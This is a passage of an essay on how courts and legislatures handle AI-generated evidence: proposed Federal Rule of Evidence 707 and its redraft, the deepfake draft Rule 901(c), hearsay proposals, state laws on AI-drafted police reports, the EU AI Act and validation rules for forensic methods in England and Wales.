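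The best-known rulings on bite marks came long after the trials. Steven Chaney went to prison in Texas in 1987, after a dentist put the odds that someone else left the mark at one in a million. The state's highest criminal court declared him innocent in 2018. Eddie Lee Howard had spent more than two decades on Mississippi's death row when the state's supreme court threw out his conviction in 2020. In both cases judges eventually acted on the science, but by then they were correcting the results of admitting the evidence.

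So the record is mixed, and judges seem readier to restrict an examiner's wording than to exclude the method. Precedent is probably part of the reason. A judge who admits fingerprint evidence can cite a century of judges who did the same, though few of them had any error rate to consider. Generative tools don't have that history yet, and the Puloka ruling shows that a judge may be strict with something new. This could change quickly if a few busy judges admit a tool's output without asking for tests, because later judges could then cite those rulings instead of test results.

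The National Academies' 2025 guide for federal judges could help, because its questions about fingerprint examiners apply equally well to a program that compares two prints. But the guide is only advice, and most judges won't consult it unless a lawyer raises the issue.

### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 covers expert testimony, so when an examiner relies on software to reach an opinion, a judge can examine the software too. But the software's output can also reach a jury without an expert. Furman explains that the witness may be someone who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program and has no idea how it works. There may be no witness at all, because Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate a computer record with a certificate, which shows that the record came from the computer but not that it is correct.

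Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, says no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

The evidence committee has been working on AI since 2023. To address this problem, it proposed a new Rule 707 and voted eight to one to release it for comment, without presuming that it should be enacted (UIC Law Library, *Proposed New FRE 707*). The version published in August 2025 required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a human would have counted as expert testimony. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

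The comment period closed on 16 February 2026. Of the 59 comments received by then, 3 supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. More arrived late, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted over 70 by its May meeting.

According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing expert rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Its best support is probably Rule 701, which bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge. A judge could use it against the officer who quotes ChatGPT. However, Rule 701 limits only the witness's opinion, and a party can argue that the officer is just reporting what appeared on a screen. When a party uses a certificate instead, there is no witness to object to. The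 association is right about cases with an expert, but the committee wrote the rule for cases without one.

The American Association for Justice submitted its comment, *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), on the last day allowed. Its members mostly represent people who sue companies, and they use a lot of routine computer records. LexVisio reports that the association warned that "machine-generated" would cover location data, surveillance footage and electronic health records. This was a good objection, because a lawyer with a crash victim's hospital chart should not have to validate the hospital's database first. Most other commenters also found the term too broad.

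Opponents also feared that the rule would encourage the unreliable evidence the committee meant to discourage. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that this was likely, because the rule sets conditions for admitting AI output without an expert, and lawyers might conclude that they could save the expert's fee. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony and should have to meet the same standard.

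Commenters also disagreed about timing. Some wanted to wait because they saw no problem in the courts yet. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts of the courts could be accurate, since a defence lawyer who doesn't know that software produced a conclusion will not object to it, and the judge will have nothing to rule on.

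### The redraft of May 2026

The committee met on 7 May 2026 and rewrote the rule. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, which addresses most of the complaint about hospital charts, and it drops the exemption for simple instruments. It spells out the requirements of Rule 702 instead of referring to them, and it requires a party to give reasonable notice before using evidence the rule covers. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the output, but a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

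The draft note has more detail, and much of it would suit a validation standard. Judges would consider:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opposing side can get access to it;
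- whether the opposing side has enough information about how and why it works.

Several of these resemble proposals by Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who attended the May meeting as a guest. In her 2017 article *Machine Testimony*, Roth argued that a machine's output can be wrong for many of the same reasons as a witness's testimony, including bias and faulty analysis, but that the usual safeguards of oaths and cross-examination don't work on machines. She proposed substitutes, such as disclosure before trial, access for testing, and the right to challenge a machine's output using its other, inconsistent outputs. That last idea is very practical for a generative tool. If an officer's software included a knife in one summary of an interview but left it out of another summary of the same interview, a jury would learn more from seeing both than from an expert's general account of language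 models.

However, the redraft wrongly puts expert explanation ahead of testing. It treats an expert who explains the system as the normal route, and "convincing validation tests" that show a low error rate as an example of the exceptional one. Yet nobody can fully explain a language model's output in this way. The committee partly recognises this in its note, under which a judge should usually reject output from a process nobody can explain, unless an expert shows how developers trained the system and proves, for example with validation studies, that it seldom errs. In that case the studies provide the evidence of reliability, and an articulate expert without them shouldn't be enough. The note also doesn't define a "low" error rate.

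The new definition of AI, which comes from a 2020 statute, may also fit generative tools badly. It covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Face recognition seems to fit, but a program that writes a paragraph or sharpens a photograph may not. A lawyer could, however, point out that a language model predicts words.

A larger limitation is that Rule 707 would apply only to output that would be *expert* testimony if it came from a person. Summarising a recorded interview takes no expertise, so a summary would probably fall outside the rule even if the software often invents details. Federal juries seldom see police reports as evidence against a defendant, because the hearsay rules generally exclude officers' written observations in criminal cases. The officer testifies instead, often after rereading the report. If the report mentions a silver Honda that the software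 invented, and the officer has come to remember seeing it, the jury hears about the car from a sincere eyewitness, and neither Rule 702 nor Rule 707 applies.

### The October meeting

In May, the committee put off sending the redraft out for comment so that it could first hear from technical experts and practising lawyers at an autumn conference. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the delay put any version of the rule more than three years from taking effect.

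The committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes, which are fakes passed off as real recordings. Such deception is a different problem from errors by a tool used in good faith, but the committee's draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), might also affect enhanced images. Under the draft, if a party produces enough evidence that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part", the other side would have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. At present, a video can usually go before the jury if a witness recognises the people in it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's reporter suggested could support a challenge under the draft. They include a missing original file and the known use of generative tools, both of which would help someone contesting an AI-sharpened photograph.

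Neither draft seems likely to be adopted. Rule 901(c) was still an unapproved working draft in October. In a federal survey, only 15 of 931 judges said they had encountered a deepfake challenge, and some committee members think the existing rules on forgery are adequate. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid disputes over the burden on lawyers and the definition of AI.

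Waiting is risky because rulemaking is slow. Even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) in summer 2026, the rule could not have taken effect until December 2028. If the committee waits until bad AI evidence is common, more than two years will therefore pass before a new rule can address it. But a definition written now could be out of date by the time it becomes law, and the committee has already discarded one definition after a single round of comments.

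Bellin proposes to close the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them, and under this proposal they generally couldn't repeat what ChatGPT told them either. Judges and lawyers use the hearsay rules every day, so the approach would be familiar. The evidence committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with software. That objection seems too closely tied to the remedy, since being unable to question a source is more reason to exclude its statement.

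It is harder to say which exceptions would admit reliable output. Many existing exceptions rest on assumptions about people, such as that someone in shock has no time to invent a story, and those assumptions don't apply to a language model. An exception for AI would need evidence of accuracy from validation tests.

### Rules that apply before trial

Legislatures have moved faster on AI-written police reports than the evidence committee has. A 2025 Utah law requires a police report written wholly or partly with generative AI to carry a disclaimer, and the officer must certify that they checked it for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring the report to name each AI program the officer used. The officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it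 keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on.

Neither law requires anyone to measure how often the software is wrong, and an officer in either state can complete the required paperwork without replaying the audio. California's retention rule makes measurement possible because it preserves the draft, while a Utah department may comply fully and have no draft to compare.

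The European Union's AI Act classes as "high-risk" any AI system meant to help police evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. Developers must manage known risks, build in logging, and state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The system must also allow effective human oversight, and the Act mentions automation bias as something overseers should be aware of.

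The Act in effect requires accuracy to be measured, but it sets no general limit on errors, and developers of these police tools can generally assess their own compliance without an outside tester. It is also uncertain which tools are covered. A program that only drafts a report may not count as evaluating evidence, and the Act exempts some tools that do narrow or preparatory tasks. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this category.

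England and Wales come closest to demanding validation in advance. The Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice, which gained legal force in October 2023, requires laboratories and police units to validate a method before using it in casework. They must define what users need from the method, set acceptance criteria, test the method against those criteria and record the results. A unit that adopts a method validated elsewhere must still show that the method works when its own staff use it. A unit probably cannot validate a comparison method properly without counting errors, though under the code the acceptable number depends on how the method will be used.

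Breaching the code does not automatically make evidence inadmissible, but a court may take the breach into account. The code covers only defined forensic activities, which include comparing fingerprints but not writing up an ordinary incident.

| Rule | Main duties | Measured error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah report law | Disclaimer, officer's certification | No |
| California report law | Disclosure, signature, retained draft, audit trail | No, but the records allow one |
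| EU AI Act, high-risk evidence tools | Logging, human oversight, declared accuracy | Yes, with no general ceiling |
| Forensic code, England and Wales | Validation before casework | In practice, for comparison methods |
| Draft Rule 707 | Proof of reliability, notice | Not always; a low rate can help prove reliability |

### Cases that never reach a gatekeeper

In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas account for 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state ones. If false details are equally common in plea and trial cases, a judge who caught every one at trial would protect about one in 17 of the convicted state defendants whose cases contain them.

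Gatekeeping can still influence a plea. A defence lawyer who expects the judge to exclude a face-recognition match can bargain harder, and the prosecutor may drop the case. This works only if the lawyer knows about the match. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that, before a defendant pleads guilty, prosecutors need not disclose evidence that would merely undermine their witnesses. A defendant might therefore plead guilty without learning that software wrote the officer's account. Utah's disclaimer requires little, but it would at least alert the lawyer to ask for the recording.

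Many serious decisions also come before any plea. The federal evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not apply to grand jury proceedings, warrants or bail decisions. They don't apply at sentencing either. Even if the proposed Rule 707 had been in force, it would not have required anyone to validate the match that put Angela Lipps in jail, because prosecutors dropped her case before trial.

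Some decisions never reach a criminal court. The safety group in Birmingham, for example, had no rule that let its members demand the source of each police claim. But a chair can ask, without needing a statute, for the source of every factual claim and whether AI supplied it.
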